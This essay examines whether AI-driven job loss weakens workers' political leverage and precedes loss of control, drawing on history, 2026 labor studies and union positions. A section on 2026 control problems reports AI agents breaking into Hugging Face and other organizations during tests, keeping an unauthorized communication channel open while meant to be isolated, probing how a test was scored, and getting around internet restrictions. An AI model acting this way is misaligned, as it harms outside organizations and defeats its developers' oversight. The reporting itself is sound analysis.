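Lords and slaveholders depended completely on the work of serfs and enslaved people, yet gave them no political rights. This refutes the idea that people have power whenever others need their work. It is a weaker objection to the leverage argument as its proponents usually mean it, because economic leverage includes the ability to withhold work. A serf who stopped working faced violence, and he couldn't look for another lord because the law bound him to the land.

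Needing people's labor can even be a reason to oppress them. Albertus, in *Landowners and Democracy*, reviews why scholars think large landowners oppose democracy. They can't hide their land from the tax collector, and they fear that a secret ballot and a free press would weaken their hold over their workers. Usmani adds that landlords often depend on coercion to keep a workforce.

The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population and made labor scarce. Historians often contrast western Europe, where many peasants used the shortage to bargain their way out of serfdom, with the east, where lords later tightened it. More valuable labor could lead to either freedom or serfdom, depending on whether peasants or lords were better organized and which side the state backed.

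The American South shows how quickly workers can lose political rights while remaining essential. During the Civil War, huge numbers of enslaved people left the plantations or stopped working for their owners, which W. E. B. Du Bois called a general strike. They could do this because Union armies gave them somewhere to go. Black men then won the vote, but Southern states later took it from most of them through violence and new laws, even though landowners still needed them to grow cotton. SSRC's *Capitalism, Democracy, and Du Bois's Two Proletariats* describes Du Bois's view that protecting those gains would have taken further struggle, and that most white workers could not imagine Black workers as allies. Once federal troops stopped supporting Black voters, their value as workers did not protect them.

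Owners of AI systems would have no reason to hold people in bondage for their labor, but they might still share another of the landowners' motives, the fear of being taxed. Data centers and power plants are nearly as hard to hide from a tax collector as fields are, and a majority without wages would have a strong reason to vote for taxing them.

### Pensioners and the workers behind them

Pensioners seem to prove that people can have political power without being needed as workers. They can't strike and most employers have no use for them, yet politicians in rich democracies are reluctant to cut their benefits. Other groups have kept power for centuries without working. Before 1832, the British electorate was made up of men with property, many of whom lived off rent.

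Where elections decide who governs, a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. But pensioners also have allies who work. Suppose that 25 of every 100 voters are retired and a party proposes to abolish the state pension. Nearly all 100 would lose, because the workers among the other 75 have paid in for years and expect to retire, and some would have to support their parents.

If AI did all the work, every voter would be in the pensioners' position, and this alliance would disappear. The money for a basic income would come from AI companies, whose owners don't expect to need one themselves. People born after the last job disappeared also couldn't say, as pensioners can, that they had earned their benefits.

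Voters would still outnumber owners, which would be enough in a functioning democracy, but it is hard to explain what would keep the democracy functioning. When a government loses an election today, it leaves partly because officials would stop carrying out its orders and soldiers might refuse to defend it. Their potential refusal also protects the votes of pensioners, who no longer work. Even pensioners' votes are therefore protected by people whose work the government needs, though there are far fewer of these people than there are workers in the whole economy.

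### From partial cases to full automation

Being needed as workers isn't enough to give people political power, since serfs, peasants and Gulf migrants have been needed and had little. A single group can also have power without being needed as workers, as pensioners and landlords do. Still, the studies by Usmani and by Dahlum and colleagues give good reason to think that workers' ability to organize and stop production helped create many democracies. It's best to regard being needed as workers as one of several supports for political power, alongside the threat of revolt, ownership of property, habits of obeying the law, and a government's need for people to staff its offices and carry its weapons.

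The third step of the leverage argument is therefore too strong if it means that influence must fall in proportion to bargaining power. Norwegians and Alaskans would not lose the vote just because oil money became a larger part of the budget. The step is more plausible as a claim about risk, since a population that can't strike has lost one way to punish a government that takes away its other rights.

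No historical case shows what would happen if a whole population lost its economic value. Saudi Arabia still needs Saudi soldiers, and every pension system has had workers to pay for it. A skeptic can fairly say that predictions about full automation go beyond the evidence, but so do assurances that democracy would survive it, because the institutions that have protected people without jobs have always depended on other people's labor.

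The order in which AI takes over different kinds of work may matter more than the total number of jobs lost. In a country where AI has replaced most office and factory workers, but people still serve as soldiers, police officers, judges and election officials, the unemployed majority would have lost the power to strike. But a president who lost an election would still need thousands of people's help to stay in office. In a second country, where nearly everyone has a job but AI runs the army and the police, a president would need far fewer people's help to do the same.

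## Is job loss coming before loss of control?

According to the leverage argument, people will lose their jobs and bargaining power before humanity loses control of its future. By the end of 2026, US employment had changed little overall, though young people were finding it harder to get into some kinds of office work. That same year, AI developers reported that their own systems had broken into other organizations' computers.

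### The US job market in late 2026

The US lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, against a forecast gain of 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*. Hourly pay was 3.0 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *US-Wirtschaft baut Stellen ab* (2026).

We can't conclude much about AI from one month of job losses. The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the US gained an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October, up from 9,700 a month in 2025. After revisions and the November loss, the average for 2026 was about 71,000. Some of that growth came from AI. Factories and construction firms cut jobs in 2025 but added almost 200,000 in the first ten months of 2026, partly because companies were building data centers.

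These figures rule out mass unemployment, but they don't reliably measure the demand for workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, reports that the country may now need almost no new jobs each month to keep unemployment steady. Immigration has fallen and baby boomers are retiring, so fewer people are competing for work. Employers could therefore need fewer workers for some time before the unemployment rate rose.

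Employers say that AI is eliminating jobs. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) lists figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which appear to show that employers blamed AI for 116,175 of the 529,914 job cuts they announced between January and August 2026. The cuts blamed on AI amount to less than one in every thousand US jobs, and some employers may be using AI as a convenient excuse. Most firms don't use AI yet. The share using it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok.

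### Young workers in jobs that AI can do

The best evidence of displacement comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared employment by age.

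Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew about 10 percent. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other groups. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

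Firms created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by pushing more of them out. Young workers' departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Drago and Laine expect "pyramid replacement" to begin with this kind of reduction in hiring.

Several details point to AI as a cause of the decline. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it as an assistant. The decline is also steepest in the states that use Claude most.

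Lost leverage might also show up in pay, which has barely changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. This could be an early sign of lost leverage, but the difference is small, and the records leave out bonuses and shares.

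The researchers say they have not shown that AI caused the hiring gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may have been hurt by something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Young workers' employment is about 18 percentage points worse in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that gap to 9 points. Adjusting for remote work and interest rates as well leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge that schools teach, so the adjustment for education may remove part of AI's effect.

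Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic in 2020, and some of their later decline only reversed that boom. Young workers' relative position in these jobs has fallen about 30 points from its 2020 peak. The first 13 points returned it to its pre-pandemic level, so the boom can't explain the remaining 17.

The gap between the most and least exposed jobs is also much smaller in a large government survey, at 2 points from 2022 to 2024 compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, and disagree mainly on education, health and government. The 19 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the whole economy.

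### Remote work as a rival explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work explains much of what others attribute to AI. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues. Both are harder when everyone works from home, so firms have more reason to hire people who already know the job.

The difficulty is that occupations ranked as well suited to remote work also tend to be ranked as well suited to AI. Software developers can do much of their work from home and with AI, while electricians can do little of theirs either way. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical.

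Suppose that remote work cuts junior hiring by 10 percent wherever it is possible, and that AI has no effect. If eight of ten AI-exposed occupations allow remote work but only two of ten other occupations do, junior hiring falls by an average of 8 percent in the exposed group and 2 percent in the rest. A researcher who looked only at AI exposure might attribute the whole 6-percentage-point gap to AI.

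Lambert and Schindler tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a large fall in the junior share of new hires when considered separately. When they were considered together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that by 2025 remote work had shifted about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts from junior to senior, relative to construction carpenters.

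The timing also supports their view. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026), the economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to decline in early 2022. By the time ChatGPT was released, the junior share of new hires in the four countries was already about 5 percentage points lower than in 2019.

Other research also suggests that factors besides AI are hurting young workers. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, estimates that remote work can explain 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24, though it calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says AI may matter more in future. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote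 work but no consistent harm from AI exposure. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in AI-exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a good reply. Even among jobs that mostly can't be done from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and bookkeeping clerk, young workers' employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. They also applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to their own payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. The disagreement may come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and defined juniors by their role and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and defined them by age.

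The gap in the payroll data also widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Remote work could explain the increase only if its effects were still building several years after the pandemic. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, don't claim to rule out large effects from AI.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but nobody knows by how much. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the displacement so far would be narrow. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the payroll data fell only about 2 percent, because growth in other jobs offset most of the loss.

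### Control problems while most people had jobs

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the company's own agents, which likely carried out the attack during a security test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, investigated separately and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the agents exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

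Anthropic disclosed a similar problem at the end of July, when it said its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI announced a wider pause in September after another agent got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported.

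These failures happened while US unemployment was close to 4 percent, and none required anyone to lose a job first. They are consistent with the idea that people could lose control of AI while jobs are plentiful.

The incidents were also far from a permanent loss of human control, because people found out what had happened, contained the agents and decided to stop training. They are mainly relevant to accidents and abrupt takeover, and provide little evidence about whether a society that gradually stopped needing its workers would end up serving them badly.

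Which problem came first depends on how serious a problem must be to count. If small signs are enough, the fall in junior hiring began before these break-ins, though Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot was already behaving in ways its developer had not intended in early 2023. If only mass displacement and a permanent loss of control count, neither has happened. Comparing a small failure of control with mass unemployment would make control problems look early only because they could be less serious and still count.

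### Do investors need automation first?

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose that displaced workers force a ban on frontier AI research. The plan can work only if workers feel the effects of automation before the most dangerous AI arrives. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that wide automation is still likely to come first, despite the obvious objection that companies face many obstacles to automating the economy and fewer to building a dangerous model.

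They reply that frontier models cost enormous sums, so investors will keep funding them only if they expect a profit. Developers therefore have to release products and show that customers will pay for them to raise money for the next model. If that holds for each generation of models, AI should automate a great deal of work before it threatens humanity's survival.

The weak point is the step from revenue to job loss. If employers paid $2,000 a year for AI tools for each of 50 million office workers, developers would collect $100 billion a year, and every worker could keep their job. If developers instead earned the $100 billion by replacing workers, at $40,000 a year per job, they would need to replace 2.5 million people. That is less than 2 percent of US employment, and many of the customers would be in other countries. Investors could also fund AI developers for years in the hope of future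 profits.

Sterri and Skjelbred weaken the argument themselves when they explain why they oppose a ban on using AI at work. They warn that investors could keep funding research during the ban while waiting for it to end. If investors did that, developers could build dangerous models without first automating much of the economy.

Developers can also use AI for their own research. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. In September it said that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce the February and August figures, so they need independent checking. Kirgis and colleagues give a reason for doubt in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). AI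 agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Even so, a developer's research could become highly automated while most of the economy carried on as before. The work of the developer's thousands of staff would change first. The research accident that Hendrycks and colleagues fear could begin in such a company.

Sterri and Skjelbred's argument would be stronger if the next generations of AI cost far more to build than companies will pay for tools that only assist their workers. Developers would then have to sell replacements for a large part of the workforce to continue, and displacement would probably come earlier. But nobody knows how much a dangerous model would cost, and AI that speeds up research might make such a model cheaper to build.

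### A forecast, a cause or a warning

The evidence from 2026 does not support a general rule that job loss comes before loss of control, which is sometimes all people mean when they call job loss an early stage. Serious control problems appeared while employment had changed little. The order is still plausible for gradual disempowerment, because an economy that no longer needs people must already have found other ways to do most of their work. But this is almost true by definition, and it doesn't rule out an accident at an AI developer years earlier.

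A stronger version of the argument is that job loss causes the later loss of control. None of the employment studies tests this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't yet establish that AI caused the fall in hiring, let alone that the fall made anything harder to control. More capable AI could explain both the hiring gap and the break-ins, even if neither affected the other. The case for a causal link therefore rests on the history of strikes and democracy.

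Job loss could also be a warning sign without causing what follows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose title refers to the canaries miners used to detect poisonous gas, treat young workers' employment as an early indicator of what AI may do to other workers. That seems reasonable, provided that remote work isn't the main cause of their job losses. Beginners do more of the routine, documented work that AI handles well, so they are likely to feel its effects early.

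Young workers' employment is much less useful as a warning about loss of control. A developer can use its most capable system internally before any outside employer can buy it, so loss of control could come before job losses. Young workers' employment may also give a false alarm if firms cut junior hiring because they expect too much of AI. A government that waited for mass unemployment before acting on AI safety could act too late.

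The evidence is therefore best for the most modest claim, that trouble among young workers may precede wider job displacement.

### Data that could decide the question

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a public dashboard that tracks employment every month by age and AI exposure. If remote work is the main cause of the hiring gap, the gap should level off and then shrink as firms learn to train beginners at a distance. If AI is the main cause, the gap should keep widening as the technology improves and spread to older workers. There is already a hint of that spread in one of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' two samples, where employment of 26-to-30-year-olds did about 7 points worse in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed.

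Studies of firms that have adopted AI would help too. Lambert and Schindler cite Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Researchers could repeat this with the much more capable systems of 2026. They would still need to account for the many ways in which early adopters differ from other firms.

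The labor share is a less precise measure of workers' leverage because it can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. A more direct test would track the total pay, including bonuses, of people who keep their jobs in occupations exposed to AI, and whether strikes in those occupations still win concessions.

The number of loss-of-control incidents will probably rise because companies run more agents. A better measure is how often agents break their limits for a given amount of work, counted by outside investigators with access to developers' records. If that rate rises while employment holds steady, the forecast that job loss comes first will look less likely. If the rate falls while AI replaces large numbers of workers, job loss will look like a separate problem, at least from the kind of failure that developers reported in 2026.

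To test whether job loss causes loss of control, researchers would have to compare countries that use similar AI but lose different numbers of jobs. Suppose one country's labor laws keep most people in work and another's don't. If officials and voters in the first can still overrule AI systems while those in the second gradually lose that ability, job loss probably contributes to the loss of control. If both countries lose that ability at the same rate, the cause is more likely to be the technology or the competition to use it, and protecting jobs would not have helped.

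## What unions have signed, said and refused

Researchers can't yet tell whether job loss makes people more likely to lose control of AI, but campaigners are already presenting the leverage argument to unions as common ground. Several unions responded during 2026. A few signed statements alongside AI safety groups, and two national union leaders asked governments to restrain frontier AI.

A union can back the same policy as safety campaigners for different reasons. Nurses, for instance, might oppose data centers because of air pollution. It therefore helps to ask whether each union accepts the safety demand (limits on how companies build or release the most capable AI), whether it accepts that AI threatens human control, and whether it accepts that job loss leads to a loss of that control. Only the third question is about the leverage argument.

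The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, responded to the Pro-Human AI Declaration through its Tech Institute. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which also represents health workers and public employees, signed the Declaration, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The head of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) wants Australia to license AI models. US nurses and electricians disagree about a proposed pause in building data centers. In the last column of the table, "no" means that the union or leader doesn't make the claim, not that they deny it.

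| Who | Accepts the safety demand? | Accepts that AI threatens human control? | Accepts that job loss leads there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO Tech Institute, March 2026 | Supports the Declaration's "spirit" without repeating its call to ban superintelligence | Agrees that humans must stay in charge | No |
| AFT and SAG-AFTRA, by signing the Declaration | Yes, including the ban | Yes | No |
| AFT, resolution of July 2026 | Wants strong regulation, but no frontier pause | Fears control by a "powerful few" | Partly: links inequality to weaker democracy |
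| Randi Weingarten, AFT president, December 2026 | Yes, an immediate pause | Yes | No |
| Melissa Donnelly, ACTU secretary, September 2026 | Yes, through licensing | Yes, as a risk worth acting on | No |
| Liz Shuler, AFL-CIO president, 2026 | Wants guardrails, rejects a data center moratorium | Fears AI companies | No |
| National Nurses United, 2026 | Supports a data center moratorium | Gives other reasons | No |
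| Electricians and building trades, 2026 | Oppose a data center moratorium | Their case is about jobs | No |

### What the AFL-CIO agreed to

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* warns of a "race to replace" people and groups its principles under five headings. In a supplemental statement dated March 4, 2026, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute supports "the spirit" of the principles and affirms the need for all five headings, including "Keeping Humans in Charge" and "Avoiding Concentration of Power".

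The headings are much easier to accept than the principles under them. Under the first heading alone, the drafters ask for the superintelligence ban, an off-switch for powerful systems, and a rule against AI that can copy or improve itself. The institute neither repeats these demands nor objects to them. Its own eight policies start with labor rights and collective bargaining, then cover copyright, training and civil rights at work. The policy closest to frontier AI is a call to give workers a lasting voice in AI research and development.

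The institute also says that "we do not concede to the notion that AI adoption is inevitable". It adds that AI has limits and can't replace the knowledge and hands-on work that many jobs require. The institute thus shares labor researchers' objection to talk of inevitability, and it disputes the first step of the leverage argument, in which AI substitutes for most people's work.

Safety campaigners also have to reject the idea that AI's course is fixed, because a ban on superintelligence makes sense only if people can decide not to build it. But they disagree with the institute about how much human work AI could do if companies kept improving it.

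In an October 2025 report, the AFL-CIO said that AI "strengthens, rather than weakens, democratic institutions" when workers have a real voice in technology (quoted in Mills Rodrigo, 2025, *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*). This resembles the third step of the leverage argument, but the federation was describing a benefit of including workers. It didn't claim that democracy would fail if employers stopped needing them.

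Unions and researchers who write about gradual disempowerment use some of the same words with different meanings, which can make their positions seem closer than they are. AFSCME, a large union of public employees, wants policies to stop AI from worsening "discrimination, bias, fraud and the disempowerment of workers". That describes bad treatment by an employer or an agency, while Kulveit and colleagues use "disempowerment" for humanity's loss of influence over its future. Shuler fears a takeover by companies, and told Eleanor Mueller of Semafor that AI companies were on "an all-out quest to take over our society".

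### Why two union leaders want to restrain frontier AI

Randi Weingarten's demands grew during 2026. In a speech in May, she called for fewer screens and less student use of AI in schools (Sparks, Education Week, 2026). According to the AFT, she said then that she was "not calling for a total ban on AI or a Chromebook bonfire".

On September 20 the AFT published *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), a column urging officials to treat safety as seriously as innovation. VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* reports the union president's view that warnings of rogue AI agents that could "dominate and even extinguish humanity" are no longer science fiction.

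In *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) called on December 1 for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier AI systems "that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks". The pause would last until there were enforceable, independently verified safeguards. She also wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities without human direction. She would let schools and hospitals keep using AI with safeguards.

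Her main reason is that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that some of the people building it say so. She adds that companies are racing each other with too little regard for workers' economic security, and that a collapse of the AI boom could damage pensions and public budgets.

The Finance Sector Union published Melissa Donnelly's article *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control* on September 17, just after she became secretary of the ACTU. Donnelly (2026) is initially suspicious of the chief executives who had called for slower development a few days earlier, because they make money when people believe their technology is extremely powerful. But researchers had also resigned over their fears for humanity, and two fierce rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed that outsiders needed time to evaluate their models. The resignations are the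 better evidence, since someone who gives up a job at an AI company has less to gain from exaggerating.

Donnelly also cites the attack on Hugging Face and asks how hundreds of OpenAI's agents could keep an unauthorized communication channel open undetected for days.

She proposes that companies get a license before selling AI models in Australia. Licensed companies would face regular safety audits, report major incidents and put guardrails on high-risk uses. Australia's AI Safety Institute would run the system and could impose stiff penalties and eventually ban an unsafe model from the market.

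This would give Australia some control over models that companies want to sell there, but little over a model that a developer in California was still testing or using only for its own research. Donnelly hopes other democracies will join in, which would make a ban more expensive for the developer.

Neither leader relies on the leverage argument. Nearly all of Weingarten's case for a pause and Donnelly's case for licensing would remain even if AI could never replace anyone's job, because a system that escapes its developer's control would still endanger teachers and bank staff. If AI were about to replace most workers but nobody had had trouble controlling it, both leaders would have strong reasons to demand bargaining rights and compensation, but much weaker ones to stop AI from improving itself.

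Workers appear in both cases mainly as members of the public. Donnelly writes that their lives "don't end when their shift does", and that they are already victims of deepfakes, harassment and intrusive surveillance. That is enough reason for a union to care about AI safety, and it's easier to defend than a five-step forecast. But it gives workers no special role in preventing a catastrophe, beyond belonging to large organizations that politicians listen to.

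Weingarten also uses "existential" in two senses. On September 15, AFT (2026) announced that she had asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to investigate the AI sector's debts, which it called an existential threat to members' retirement security. She repeats that warning in her December article, a few paragraphs after using "existential" to describe risks to humanity. Counting every use of the word as support for the safety movement would overstate how much of her concern is about control of AI.

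### What the AFT voted for

In July 2026, five months before Weingarten's call for a pause, the AFT adopted *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a resolution on AI's effects on democracy, the environment, work, children and inequality. It contains most of the premises of the leverage argument. The union warns that automation threatens to displace workers, that working people face "declining economic power", and that economic inequality weakens democracy.

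The AFT doesn't connect these claims by arguing that workers will lose their political power because employers stop needing them. It blames the flow of money to a few billionaires, investors and technology companies, and it fears that decisions about war and public life will end up with "a powerful few". This would be a concentration of power among humans, which rules and taxes might still reverse.

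The AFT wants workers to have an enforceable right to negotiate over AI before employers buy it, and to refuse unsafe or untested systems that employers adopt without consulting them. It wants taxes on large technology companies, profits from AI and big automation systems to fund schools, health care, pensions and support for displaced workers. It also demands democratic oversight of AI and opposes its unrestricted use in war, but it doesn't ask developers to stop building more capable models.

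The union's clearest statement on lost economic power and its president's clearest statement on catastrophe are in different documents. Someone could combine them into the leverage argument, but neither the union nor Weingarten has.

### Money from the companies

The AFT trains teachers to use AI at its National Academy for AI Instruction. World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) reports that the academy has a five-year budget of $23 million, with $12.5 million from Microsoft, $10 million from OpenAI and $500,000 from Anthropic. The outlet is hostile to the union's leadership, but Mills Rodrigo reports the same total from the same three companies.

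The funding comes to $4.6 million a year, or about $2.50 for each of the AFT's 1.8 million members. The union could probably run without the money, but the academy couldn't run on its present scale. The World Socialist Web Site quoted Weingarten saying "We went to them, they didn't come to us". The quote revealed nothing new, since she presents the partnership as a way for teachers to shape the technology.

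Despite the funding, she makes demands that would hurt her funders, such as a frontier pause, which would stop some of the most valuable work at OpenAI and Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *'Hit The Brakes'* (2026) reports that by December both companies' chief executives had said publicly that AI development should slow down, so her position differed less from theirs than it would have a year earlier. She still asks for more than they offered, because she considers voluntary assurances inadequate and wants binding public rules.

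A skeptic could also object that she relies on warnings from people at companies that fund her academy and profit when people think AI is powerful. This objection applies less to Donnelly because she cites an actual attack, which METR investigated separately.

In September, Microsoft and the academy signed a safety and privacy standard for AI in schools. Weingarten called it "iron-clad" and now offers such commitments as a model for frontier AI. The World Socialist Web Site counters that the standard excludes general-purpose products such as Copilot and Teams, protects only school districts that ask for it, and expires in two years. If that's accurate, the standard would be a poor model for governing frontier developers, because their most dangerous systems are also general-purpose.

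The AFT's own resolution contains a similar tension. In it, the union supports AI research that is free from industry funding, but also promises to promote the academy.

### The split over data centers

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause construction of AI data centers until the federal government has safeguards in place. National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants support it, according to Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*. The nurses' co-president, Jamie Brown, called the rapid spread of data centers a crisis for public health, the environment and workers' rights.

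A moratorium could slow frontier AI, since developers need data centers to train and run their models. But Brown's reasons would also apply to a data center that only stored photographs. Safety campaigners who count her as an ally on this bill can't assume she would oppose training a new model in an existing data center.

Electricians and other building workers are on the other side. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) has asked its 900,000 members to lobby against any moratorium. Andrea Hsu reports in NPR's *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that the building trades are "loving" the boom. In June, Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions, attended the groundbreaking for a 1.4-gigawatt data center that Oracle and OpenAI are planning in Michigan.

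Sanders's chief political adviser, Faiz Shakir, replies that these jobs are temporary and could lead to the loss of many long-term jobs elsewhere. Don Slaiman, an IBEW political coordinator, disputes that they are temporary. He told Hsu that the union has contracts running years into the future and that its members will keep upgrading the equipment inside the buildings.

Both may be right, since an electrician can have steady work for a decade in a data center that helps to replace her neighbor's office job. In the leverage argument, workers lose power as a group, but for now some are gaining power because AI companies badly need them.

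Electricians could do more than teachers to slow AI by withholding their work. Refusing to wire new data centers would soon affect developers, whereas a teachers' strike would not interrupt AI training. But the workers with the most leverage over AI companies also have the strongest financial reason not to use it, and the union leader calling for a frontier pause has little leverage over those companies except through politics.

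Shuler tried to keep the federation united. She told Mueller that delegates debated data centers on the AFL-CIO's convention floor and agreed that the centers should have the support of local communities, pay their fair share, limit their use of water and electricity, and provide good union jobs. When Mueller asked, Shuler confirmed that this position ruled out supporting a moratorium.

That position makes sense for a federation that includes both nurses and electricians. But its conditions cover only how companies build and run data centers, so a company could meet all of them and still train a model that nobody can control.

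### How Sanders joins the two fears

When Sanders makes the case to workers, he talks about jobs. In April 2026 he stood with Shuler, Weingarten and the auto workers' president, Shawn Fain, and asked how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reports that he was gathering union leaders to press Congress for the data center moratorium. Shuler called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous", and Fain demanded that the working class get its fair share of the profits.

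Six months earlier, Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee had published *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), which estimates that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years, including those of 89 percent of fast food and counter workers and 64 percent of accountants.

To get this number, the staff had ChatGPT go through the government's catalogue of job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. The result is a language model's guess about tasks, not a forecast of what employers will do, and the staff concede that nobody knows what will happen. Shuler warned about displacement in April 2026 using a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace about 7 percent of US workers in ten years, Broadband Breakfast reports. She compared that to the population of Pennsylvania, about 13 million people, and Sanders's figure is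 more than seven times that.

The leverage argument depends on how many jobs disappear. If 7 percent of workers lost their jobs over a decade, many people would suffer, but employers would still need nearly everyone else. If most jobs disappeared, strikes would lose much of their force. A union that accepts Shuler's figure can worry about displacement without expecting workers as a whole to become powerless.

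One passage in the staff report does connect job loss to control of AI. The staff observe that software engineers are now creating their own replacements, which could then create further replacements. If AI takes over the work of the people who build it, those people lose their jobs and their oversight of AI at the same time. This link is more direct than the five steps, but it depends on a small and unusual part of the workforce. AI that creates its own replacements is also close to the recursive self-improvement that Weingarten wants to ban.

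In September, Sanders put loss of control first. On September 12 he wrote that slowing down was not enough for someone racing toward a cliff, and urged Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a treaty to pause AI and ban superintelligence. Three days later he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington event organized by the Future of Life Institute, the AI safety nonprofit that issued the Declaration's principles. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that he warned of AI surpassing human intelligence and escaping control. He announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently.

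Sanders complained at the assembly that the public has had "virtually no input" into AI and that leaders motivated by profit are making the decisions. His staff had also blamed corporate executives for the threat to jobs. In his account, layoffs and the danger of a system that nobody can stop share a cause, because a few rich people decide how fast to develop AI and how to use it, and everyone else bears the consequences.

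This is easier to support than the leverage argument. It doesn't require job loss to come first, so it fits the break-ins of 2026, which happened while most people had jobs. It also suits unions, which already think owners have too much say. It doesn't depend on any claim about what will happen to democracy when employers stop needing workers.

The Senate staff want workers to elect at least 45 percent of the directors of large companies and receive at least 20 percent of the stock. Those changes could alter how a company shares its profits or decides on layoffs. But an AI developer with worker directors could still lose control of a system if its engineers didn't know how to make it safe, and the directors might also fear falling behind a rival. Sanders seems to recognize this, since he proposes a ban and a treaty for superintelligence.

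Steve Bannon spoke right after Sanders on the same stage and also called for limits on the AI companies, but he said that "we're not doomers". He wants to cut off exchanges of chips and knowledge with China and remove Chinese nationals from American AI labs, while Sanders's treaty would need China's cooperation.

### Cooperation on labor's terms

In an April 2026 letter, 40 organizations asked Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI legislation (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The unions that signed include the AFL-CIO, the AFT, the Communications Workers of America, the Service Employees International Union and the Writers Guild of America West. Two groups that work on AI safety, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also signed. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the organizers delivered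 the letter.

The signatories write about discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and the economic stability of families. They say the risks of technological change "are not new" and that AI is making older problems worse, in a labor market where employers already have too much power. Many safety campaigners, by contrast, fear frontier AI because it could do things that no earlier technology could. The letter contains no demand for a pause and no warning about loss of control.

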